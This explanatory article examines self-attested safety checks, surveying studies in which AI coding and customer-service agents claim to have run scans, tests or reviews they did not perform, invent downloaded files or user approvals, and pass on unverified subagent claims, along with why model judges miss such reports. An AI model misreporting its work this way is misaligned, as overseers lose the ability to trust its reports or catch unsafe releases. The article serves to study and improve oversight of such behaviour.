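# Self-attested safety checks: when an AI agent reports its own compliance

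## What is a self-attested safety check?

A self-attested safety check is one whose outcome depends on information from the party being checked. The problem is older than AI, and also arises when a company vouches for its own accounts. It has become pressing with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, such as those for reading files, running commands and calling services. People now give agents safety work along with ordinary work, and often learn how it went only from the agent's own report.

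Suppose a software company is about to publish a new release of its product. It tells a coding agent to scan every file for exposed passwords, which anyone reading the published code could use to log in. It also tells the agent to run the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the product works as it should. The agent later writes, "scan complete, no findings, all tests pass", and the company publishes the release.

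The agent could have produced that sentence without opening a single file.

### Who does what

An agent works in a loop. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, describes the usual form: the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, observes the result and reasons again, until the task is complete or it hits a limit. A tool call is a request to do something, such as open a file or run a command. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the tool calls, returns the results and determines when the task is finished.

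The transcript is the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The report is the agent's final statement of what it did and found. The overseer is the person, company or program that required the check and relies on its result. In the release example, the overseer is the software company, and the required checks are the scan and the test run.

The model writes the report, while the tool results in the transcript come from the harness. If a scan ran, the transcript contains its command and output, which are absent if it never ran. The state of the world is separate from both the report and the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this last distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

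### Five claims in one sentence

"Scan complete, no findings, all tests pass" reads as one statement. It carries at least five claims:

1. The check ran: the scanner and the test suite really executed.
2. It ran on the right version: the files it examined are the files the company publishes.
3. It covered everything required: every file, every test.
4. It gave the stated result: the scanner found nothing and no test failed.
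5. The result was acted on: someone removed any password that turned up, fixed or reported any failed test, and sent out the files that had passed.

Any of these can fail while others hold, and there are real cases of each. Most of the cases below come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which collected conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded. They concern everyday programming more than safety, but safety checks can fail in the same ways.

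Deciding whether a check ran requires a rule for what counts as running one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running tests, executing the finished program on a concrete input, compiling it, or opening the finished file to inspect it. It does not count a remark that the work "looks correct" or a bare signal that the task is complete. An agent can also wrongly report that it made an edit. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent listed seven places in a program where it said it had added a pop-up hint, but at one of them it had only loaded the supporting code without displaying the hint.

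The claim about which version was checked is easier to overlook. One agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older version of the code, and the new version had not yet started. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found the same fault. In four of six reports on newly built agents that the record contradicted, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form, or for a path through the code that had never run. Similarly, in the release example, an agent that edits the code after its tests pass has not tested the version the company will publish.

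An agent's coverage of a set of files depends on how strictly it is measured. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five file-review jobs, including a go/no-go decision on shipping a payments service. Their measure is deliberately lenient. It counts a file as touched once the agent has received a single line that appears in no other file, so an agent that has seen only line 1 can touch the file and still miss a defect on line 20. This standard is too weak for a password scan, because a password takes up only one line, which the agent may not have seen.

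An agent can misreport the result of a check that ran correctly. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a program that looks for errors in code, and filtered the output to show only the summary: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that summary alongside a list of errors, so the summary showed that the check had run but not whether the code had passed. A later run found an error.

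An agent can also make a mistake when acting on a check's result. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the wrong place and reported "Done." Every test result it cited was true, but the developer's request for the changes still showed the old, conflicting version.

Financial auditors have long broken statements into separate claims like this. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sorts the assertions managers make in their accounts into five categories. Two of them, "existence or occurrence" (the recorded transactions took place) and "completeness" (nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing), match claims in the list above almost exactly. Auditors separate these assertions because evidence for one may not support the other. Evidence that a recorded sale happened doesn't show that the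 company recorded all its sales, just as a log entry proving that a scanner started doesn't show how many files it read.

### The definition and its proof

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, a paper on what entitles software to treat an agent's work as done, define the term formally. They write a check on a subject *s* as

*Q*(*f*(*s*)),

where *f* reads off a value that is meant to show whether the subject has some property, and *Q* is the criterion that this value must meet. A check is self-attested when the subject has control of that value: it can make *f* return whatever it likes, whether or not it has the property.

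In the release example, *s* is the agent together with the release it hands over, and the property is that the release contains no exposed passwords. The company reads the number of findings in the agent's report, so *f*(*s*) is that number. The criterion *Q* is that the number is zero. Here *f*(*s*) = 0, so the release passes. But the agent wrote the report, so it can make *f*(*s*) equal 0 even when a settings file contains an exposed password.

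If a check is self-attested, some subject passes it without having the property. To see why, suppose a subject *s*\* lacks the property and sets *f*(*s*\*) to any value that *Q* accepts. Then *Q*(*f*(*s*\*)) is true, so *s*\* passes the check. The only exception is a *Q* that accepts no value, which no subject can pass.

The proof holds however demanding *Q* is. The company could insist on zero findings, a list of every file scanned, the scanner's version number and the time of the run, but the agent can write all four if the company reads them from its report. The company could prevent this with a different *f*, in which a program that the agent cannot alter runs the scanner over the release and counts the findings. The agent can still affect that count by removing passwords from the files, but then the property holds, as the company wanted. If the agent can edit the scanner's list of files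 to skip, however, it controls *f* again.

Self-attestation is hard to spot by reading a check. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the line of code that fetches the value looks identical whether the value comes from the harness or from the subject. An audit of their own software turned up three self-attested checks.

A required check can also be self-attested in some of its five claims and sound in others. Suppose the harness logs every command and the company reads the log. The agent then no longer controls the answer to whether the scanner ran. But it may still choose which folder the scanner checks, and if the company takes the agent's word that the folder held the whole release, the coverage claim is still self-attested.

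The proposition shows only that an agent can pass a self-attested check without having the property, not how often this happens. An honest and competent agent also passes, and deserves to. The definition requires only that the agent can set the value, not that it wants to deceive anyone. How often agents get it wrong has to be measured. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 sampled work reports.

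### False reports, mistaken reports and worthless checks

A release can go out with a password in it after three quite different failures, and they call for different repairs.

A self-attested check can fail because the agent's report is false and its own transcript contradicts it. Smyth and colleagues call this an overclaim: the agent's final response asserts an action, or a degree of completion, that evidence already available to the agent rules out. If a release has 60 files and the agent opened 40, "I scanned all 60" is an overclaim. A list of findings that never mentions the other 20 files is an omission, because it leaves the gap undisclosed without denying it. "I scanned 40 of 60" is an admission and a good report, although the check remains unfinished. Sorting reports this way doesn't require guessing the agent's intent, which nobody can infer from a transcript with much confidence.

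Baek and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that made a false report about following a safety rule. The agent was handling a refund for a customer whom the shop's records marked as a risk, and policy forbade telling the customer so. The agent restated the rule in its reasoning, but disclosed the internal risk information anyway and then reported that it had not.

A report is mistaken when nothing in the transcript contradicts it but the agent concluded more than its work supported. "All clean" was a report of this kind. In another example from the collection by Yang and colleagues, an agent tried to fix a plug-in that kept hanging. It ran the plug-in in isolation against a stand-in for the real program, saw it load in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it "should start normally". The test was too narrow to support that assurance, and the plug-in hung on the next attempt.

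From outside, the source of an error can be impossible to settle. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of code fixes on a live platform for AI agents. In two of the ten, the fix existed but not in the file that the announcement named. Either the fix had gone into the wrong file, or it had gone into the right one and the announcement had the name wrong, and the code alone could not show which. (A human author operated the announcing account, so the case is no evidence about how AI models behave. The ambiguity would be the same for any author.)

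An agent can also do everything it was told and report it accurately when the check itself is worthless. Bhardwaj and colleagues released a task in which an agent had to repair a set of accounts that did not balance, and a program then confirmed that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so deleting the books was the easiest way to pass. They also released a checker for invented legal citations that passed the made-up case *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*. The checker recognised citations by the names of law reports on a reference list, so it never examined citations to unlisted reports. Fabricated citations are more likely than genuine ones to name an unlisted report.

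They call this defect vacuity, meaning that a check passes when the thing it should check is absent. A password scanner with an empty list of patterns would have the same defect. It would run on the right version, read every file and accurately report no matches. The fix is to require first that the thing be present, as the repaired accounts checker now does for all the original transactions. This doesn't help with a self-attested check, where nothing is missing and the problem is that the agent supplied the value itself. Nor would an honest agent fix the scanner, which would still be unable to recognise a password.

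### Where self-attested checks occur

The simplest case is the report an agent gives a person at the end of a task. Developers hand over the task, come back later and decide from the agent's summary what to accept. In longer projects, the next reader may be another agent, which continues from the previous agent's record and has even less reason to retrace the work.

In a second setting, a program acts on the report and no one reads it. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plug-in for its model Claude, feeds the same task back to the model until the model outputs an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. Here *f* searches the agent's output for the phrase and *Q* tests whether it is there. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a harness that also relies on the agent's own report. Its documentation, as quoted by Bhardwaj and colleagues, describes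 completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. The harness checks who is entitled to declare the work finished, but not whether the declaration is true.

Some systems are only partly self-attested. For the goal command in its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic uses a separate evaluator to decide whether the agent has met the user's condition. The evaluator judges by what the agent has brought up in the conversation and does not run commands or read files on its own. Another party therefore applies the criterion *Q*, but *f* still draws on material that the agent selected. Such an evaluator might well catch an agent that never ran the tests, but it would be less likely to catch the filtered Biome output, because the missing errors never entered the conversation.

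The last setting is the safety document, often called a system card, that an AI developer publishes about its own model. Here the subject is the developer together with its model, and the overseer is a regulator, a customer or the public. A statement that the developer ran a set of dangerous-capability tests and found the results acceptable can be divided into the same five claims as the password scan, including the claim that the tested version is the one on sale. Some of these documents now include measurements of how often the model falsely claims to have completed a task, so the evidence about the agent's self-reports is itself a self-report by the developer. Financial auditors in the equivalent position do ask a company's staff what happened, but under the PCAOB standard "inquiry of company personnel, by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to support a conclusion that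 one of the company's controls works.

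## How often do AI agents report checks they did not carry out?

Published estimates range from about 2% to about 80%. Much of the gap arises because researchers have counted different kinds of false report and divided by different totals. An agent that finishes nearly all its jobs can misreport most of the unfinished ones and still misreport few jobs overall. Some of the evidence comes from tests, where researchers set the task and can establish what the agent did. The rest comes from logs of real programming sessions, where nobody arranged for the agent to fail.

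### File reviews that agents could have finished

OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues' test suite of five file-review jobs, most closely resembles the password scan. In each job, the agent has a folder of files to review, can open all of them, and reports on its work at the end.

The smallest job is a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and 2,253 lines of code. The others are a review of 100 files of cloud-infrastructure settings, a go/no-go decision on a payments service with 221 files, the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents in a software team's backlog. The researchers planted 15 defects across the five jobs. One is a fraud alarm whose response is switched off, and another is a nightly backup that reports success although its remote copy has been failing for weeks.

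Twelve models attempted each job 20 times. Eight came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and ran in those companies' own command-line tools. The other four, open-weight models that anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs. Each of the eight company models could fit any one set of files in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompts applied no pressure and asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

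A program used each transcript to identify which files the agent had touched, under the lenient one-line rule. Runs in which the agent had touched every file passed automatically. For the rest, the model Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files, and labelled the run an overclaim, an omission or an admission. The researchers repeated this labelling eight times for each run, and all eight labels agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only implied it.

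Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). The agent overclaimed in 409 of those runs (52.8%), did not disclose the gap in another 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in the remaining 152. So 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs, were misleading.

Every model misled readers in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always either admitted that a review was incomplete or denied it. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in another 66%. It had the lowest rate of false claims, yet it misled readers more often than Opus 5 did.

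Some agents claimed to have checked far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Opus 5 told the user it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. A true statement can also mislead by omission. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of the files, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Some reports of partial work were honest. In one proof review, Opus 5 said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

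Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, compared with 42.0% for omission runs and 58.2% for overclaiming runs. Runs with an admission missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers had a warning. The misses depended on what the agents had seen, not on the false claims. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not.

The agents behind that 32.4% had opened every file. The one-line rule partly explains the figure, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half of the lines. But agents also missed defects in text they had been given. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, then said it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest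 that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page, though this is only their interpretation.

The researchers themselves say that these rates do not generalise very far. They used only five jobs, which they made long and tedious, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tuned the jobs mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made the results for Anthropic's models look worse. The 67.9% also needs careful interpretation, because the jobs ask for a one-page brief, and a sensible reviewer might search selectively instead of opening every file. It is therefore sometimes reasonable for an agent to leave a file unopened, but still wrong for it to claim to have read that file.

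### Sharing the reading among subagents

If agents skip files because the job is tedious, one remedy is to split it up. Several of the tools let an agent start subagents, which each take part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half the runs and requiring them in the other half.

The average share of lines read rose from 67% to 87%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

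Based on the researchers' counts, requiring subagents reduced misleading reviews from 276 in 600 (46%) to 183 in 600 (about 31%). Admissions of incomplete work became even rarer. The researchers conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. That is right about the incomplete reviews, but someone who receives the reports cares about the total number of misleading ones.

Delegation also puts one self-attested check inside another, because the main agent oversees its subagents and may take their word that a check was done. In the Opus 5 system card, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

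### Jobs that fail or cannot succeed

Agents in OverclaimBench could always have made their reports true by finishing the work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that option by giving 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle: a broken file reader, a file that did not contain the answer, an unreadable file beside a readable one with a similar name, a missing download tool, or a document that did not exist. The honest response was to report the obstacle.

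When the file reader was broken, the models answered without disclosing the failure or the real source of their answer in an average of 62.5% of tasks. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they wrote one themselves and presented it as the download in 45% of tasks, even under a lenient standard that counted any hint that the file was synthetic as honesty. GPT-5 also wrote substitute files but labelled them, so its rate was zero. Some agents gave a definite answer even though their logs showed they had registered the problem, such as one that recorded "Dose found: None" in a task about a medicine.

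Two follow-up experiments are relevant to how people ask for safety checks. Many of the tasks required the agent to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. When the researchers dropped that requirement, concealment by DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, and two other models also improved. A company that asks its agent for only "pass" or "fail" imposes the same kind of format, which leaves no place to report that the scanner would not start. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced concealment among the three models from 64–83% to 25–50%.

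Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked instead at ordinary failures in existing tests. He calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have completed the task but a program's check of the final state shows that it did not. In AppWorld, one of these tests, agents handle payments, shopping and email in simulated apps, then write either "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani found 1,879 failed runs with such a status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

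This high figure comes from old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and covers only part of the data. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever had happened, so their status field was useless to an overseer. He also excluded 3,120 runs that had stopped without writing any status.

His other test, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and involves newer models. Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs there, and he classified 616 of them as false successes, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Among failures, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to include arguments that an action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

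The type of task made an even larger difference. False successes were 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the device independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can check them. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from a single telecom setting with 15 false successes, and that setting also differs from the others in other ways.

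### Model judges and confident endings

No company can have people read every transcript, so companies usually have a second model read them and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this on tau2-bench with five judge models and five styles of prompt. He scored the judges on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the judge always rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

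The judges were responding to tone. When an agent closed with phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", three judges rated the task as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. They recognised failures that agents admitted, but mistook failures for successes when the agent sounded pleased. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, although half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

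Yang and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, both the report and the transcript and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the ones that human annotators had marked. When they had it pick out each checkable claim and compare it with the records, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These scores can't be compared with Advani's because the task was different, but the same model's improvement is good evidence that checking claim by claim helps.

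Lenient judging can still distort these rates. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, had a small Claude model decide whether an agent's log supported the claims in its report, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human reader for 36%. The researchers therefore discarded the model's overall rate of unsupported claims. OverclaimBench is less exposed to this problem because a program determines which files the agent opened before any judge reads the report.

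### What happens in ordinary use

The lowest figures come from real coding work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research lab Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers chose to contribute to, and the rest came from Transluce's staff. Zhang classed a session as "overselling" if the agent's account would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supported. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the staff sessions. Transluce had reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed actions it had never taken.

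A false account counted as "severe" only if it had serious consequences, such as leaving untested code live in a product, or was flagrant, as when the agent noted in its reasoning that a check had never happened and then reported otherwise. A second model then argued against each severe verdict. Without the severity requirement, Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions and 5.7% of its own.

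In several of the severe cases, agents falsely reported a safeguard, by claiming that a review had passed before it had finished or by inventing a human approval. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user and record the decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent chose an answer to each question itself and saved the results as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

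Transluce's 34.7% is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found in work reports. Both studies used data from SWE-chat, but one relied on human annotators and the other on a model. The two figures are best read as rates of unreliable reports, and many of the errors are small. For instance, Transluce counted a report that listed a menu link under "Verified working" when the page was behind a login the agent could not get past. The agent had written the link and deployed it successfully, so the claim was probably true.

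Few of these errors appear to concern a check that never ran. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 of the inaccurate claims that agents had admitted to when challenged. Most of them, 69%, overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action had taken place or what it had changed, and 21 (6.2%) misreported the result of a check. But developers only complain about problems they notice, and a test that never ran is harder to notice than a broken button, because it leaves no visible sign if the code happens to be sound. False claims to have run a check are therefore probably more common than their share of complaints suggests.

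AI agents have reported checks they did not carry out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" without running the tests. Its log held twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches of the test files.

The main finding is that, across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions the agent had taken. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. These omissions aren't dishonest, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and nobody would read it. But when a report doesn't mention a step, the reader can't tell whether the agent carried it out.

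They also compared the reports with the plans that agents had written beforehand. Agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions implied by its report resembled the plan instead of the log. The measure is crude because a typical report contains only four claims, and it doesn't show that agents claimed the specific steps they had dropped. The pattern is still worrying for required checks, since they are usually in the plan.

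*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered the largest body of real work, 20,574 sessions between September 2024 and April 2026. The study used a model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of them, the agent reported its own work inaccurately. Typically, the agent announces that a test or deployment succeeded, and the developer's next message shows that it failed. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit condition and reported it as met.

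Where the conversation showed how an episode of any kind ended, the agent had corrected itself in 3% of cases and had needed the developer to push back in 91%. The overall rate of episodes fell over the period, while the share involving inaccurate reports rose. That share rose because faulty code and misread projects made up a shrinking share of the complaints, so the rise doesn't mean false reports became more frequent.

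Some evidence is more favorable to the agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, checked two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and found that they had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims. In one, Codex began its message by saying that two functions were implemented, then said that its own tests were failing because a package was missing. The contrast with OverclaimBench probably has to do with effort. An agent can run a test suite with a single command, but reading 240 proofs takes far more work than claiming to have read them.

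The errors also tend to overstate what agents completed. In *AgentSWE*, where coding agents built other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial work or failure. Thirty reports are not many, but the direction is what one would expect, and it makes an agent's admission that it skipped a check more believable than its claim that it carried one out.

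Developers have begun to track this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI, in its card for GPT-5.6, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

### Why the rates run from 2% to 80%

Setting out what each study counted, and out of what, removes much of the apparent conflict.

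| Study | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Severe overselling | Public sessions | 1.8% |
| Advani | False success in customer service | All runs | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-report that a developer challenged | Episodes with an objection | 22.6% |
| Transluce | Overselling of any severity | Public sessions | 34.7% |
| Advani | False success in customer service | Failed runs | 36% |
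| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | 37% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | All runs | 55% |
| Advani | False success in AppWorld | Failed runs with a stated outcome | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | Incomplete runs | 80.4% |

Advani's customer-service figure rises from 6% to 36% when only the denominator changes, and Transluce's rises from 1.8% to 34.7% when a different severity threshold is applied to the same sessions. Tang and colleagues' 22.6% is the easiest figure to misread, because it is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained an inaccurate report that a developer challenged, and the share is lower if some sessions had more than one.

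Differences in the work account for more of the spread. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt says the agents he uses often oversell their work, but adds that he gives them unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and leaves them to run alone for long periods. He expects this to make the problem more common and more visible than in typical use. OverclaimBench's tasks are designed to be similar. But harder tasks don't raise every rate. In AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. Harder tasks produce more failures to misreport, but those failures may also be harder for the agent to overlook.

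The studies of real sessions probably miss many cases. Tang and colleagues could count only what developers objected to in writing. Transluce told its judge to treat a session as not severe if the transcript left doubt. It also found lies of omission difficult to detect, because the evidence was something missing from a long record.

A rate per session is also a poor measure of how agents handle required checks, because many sessions don't contain one. Transluce measured a related behaviour, agents weakening or skipping a review of their own work, and found severe cases in 1.9% of the public sessions. A single user accounted for almost half of those cases, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules, which gave agents more reviews to skip. A company that requires checks should therefore expect problems more often than the per-session average.

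Such a company most needs to know what share of the reports that say "complete" are false. None of the rates in the table measures this directly, but the OverclaimBench counts give a lower limit. Only 366 runs touched every file, even by the one-line standard, so at most 366 claims of a complete review could be true. Another 409 runs claimed one falsely. At least 53% of the claims to have reviewed everything were therefore false, on jobs that the researchers had deliberately made long and tedious.

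## How much should an unverified report change anyone's mind?

Claims of a complete review in OverclaimBench were true at most 47% of the time, but only 32% of all runs were complete, so a reader who saw such a claim had some reason to become more confident that the review was complete. How much more confident depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an agent makes a given report if it did the check, divided by the chance that it makes the same report if it did not.

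Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, connects this ratio to belief:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the agent did the check divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3. The report changes these odds only if an agent that did the check would be more or less likely to write it than an agent that did not. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an economics paper on how people should read evidence from interested parties, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A neutral signal leaves beliefs unchanged. A ten-page account of a scan is therefore no stronger evidence than the word "done" if an agent that skipped the scan would be just as likely to write it.

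Neutral reports do occur. The two agent designs in Advani's data that always wrote "success" when they finished had a ratio of 1.

### The ratio in real counts

Of the 1,140 runs by Smyth and colleagues, 366 touched every file and 774 did not. Agents claimed a full review in 409 of those 774, or 52.8%. Nobody labelled the claims in the 366 complete runs, so this calculation makes the assumption most favorable to the agents, that they claimed a full review in all 366. Such a claim is then 1 ÷ 0.528, or about 1.9, times as likely in a complete run as in an incomplete one. Multiplying the initial odds of 366:774 by this ratio gives 366:409, or a 47% probability that a run was complete when the agent said it was.

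That is an upper limit. If only 80% of the complete runs claimed completeness, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 42%. If fewer than 53% did, a claim of completeness would be evidence that the review was *incomplete*.

The ceiling also relies on a lenient rule that counts a file as touched if the agent read one line of it. A password scan needs something closer to reading every line, and only 19.3% of runs, about 220, read every line that the researchers could trace. With 220 true claims and at least 409 false ones, the probability that a claim is true would be 35% or less.

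The same arithmetic works for other starting points and other agents. The last two rows of this table use Advani's customer-service runs, where "done" means the final state of the database was correct.

| Situation | Chance the work was done, before the report | False claims when it was not done | Likelihood ratio, at most | Chance after the claim, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, all runs | 32% | 53% | 1.9 | 47% |
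| Same agents, if they finished 95% of jobs | 95% | 53% | 1.9 | 97% |
| An agent that falsely claims only 2% of the time | 32% | 2% | 50 | 96% |
| Advani, all customer service | 82% | 36% | 2.8 | 93% |
| Advani, telecom only | 89% | 3% | 29 | 99.6% |

A company whose agent finishes 95% of its jobs could easily overestimate the value of the agent's reports. In 1,000 jobs, the agent would leave 50 unfinished and falsely claim to have finished about 26 of them. Of its 976 claims, 950 would be true, so the reports would raise a reader's confidence by only about two points, from 95% to 97%. The rest of that confidence would come from the agent's high completion rate, which would not hold on long, tedious jobs.

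The 2% in the table is a share of unfinished jobs, and few published figures are calculated that way. Transluce's 1.8% for severe overselling, for instance, is a share of all sessions. Using that figure in this formula would make the reports look far more informative than anyone has shown them to be.

Pooling twelve models also hides differences between them. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, so its ratio could be as high as 10. But it usually made no statement about coverage when it had skipped files, and it may do so just as often when it has read everything. If it claimed completeness in only a tenth of its complete runs, its ratio would be about 1, and its claim would be almost no evidence of a full review despite the low rate of false claims.

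### When an agent admits failure

How much an admission should change anyone's mind depends on how many times more likely an agent is to admit a gap when there is one than when there is none. Agents admitted the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete OverclaimBench runs, or about 20%. OverclaimBench labelled admissions only among incomplete runs, so its counts don't include how often agents admit a gap that isn't there and cannot show how reliable an admission is.

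How much an admission should change the estimate depends heavily on the missing number, which is how often agents that had touched every file still reported a gap. If they did so 1% of the time, an admission would raise the probability of a gap from 68% to about 98%. If they did so 10% of the time, it would raise it only to about 81%.

There is good reason to expect the lower figure in most settings, because an admission usually leads to more work or a rejected result, and an agent that has finished gains nothing by saying it hasn't. The record contradicted none of the admissions in *AgentSWE*, which also supports the lower figure. Sometimes only part of an admission is believable. "I scanned 40 of 60 files" is strong evidence that 20 files went unscanned, but the claim to have scanned the other 40 is an ordinary claim of success.

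Admissions are poor evidence when they are routine. If an agent ends every report with "some files may need further review," that line doesn't help a reader tell which reports have problems. Admissions are also poor evidence when they are convenient for the agent. If a company tells its agent to skip the scan whenever the scanner fails to start, the agent can finish soonest by reporting a failed start.

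An agent's general doubt about the quality of its work is even weaker evidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate, at several points in each of 100 tasks, the chance that a coding agent built on the same model would succeed. Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of the tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within five percentage points. An overseer who stopped the work whenever doubt appeared would have discarded good work along with bad. This finding may not apply to a statement like "I did not run the tests", because the models were predicting whether code would pass, whereas an agent can check in its own transcript whether it ran the tests.

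The same experiment shows that a less confident report isn't necessarily more informative. When Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers of finished code to look for bugs before estimating its chance of success, GPT's confidence dropped by 11 points on code that passed and 12 on code that failed. Its estimates came closer to the true success rate but were no more useful for distinguishing good code from bad. Claude's and Gemini's confidence dropped more on failing code than on passing code, which would be an improvement, but the samples were too small to establish it.

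### Talk that costs nothing

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a listener should believe a speaker who is free to say anything. They call what the speaker says cheap talk, meaning that it affects what either side gains or loses only through the listener's response.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company, Rayco, which must give her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally wants only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Similarly, an agent whose only aim was a safe release would have no reason to lie about its compliance, but an agent whose aim was to have its work accepted would report compliance either way, and a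 reader would learn nothing from the report.

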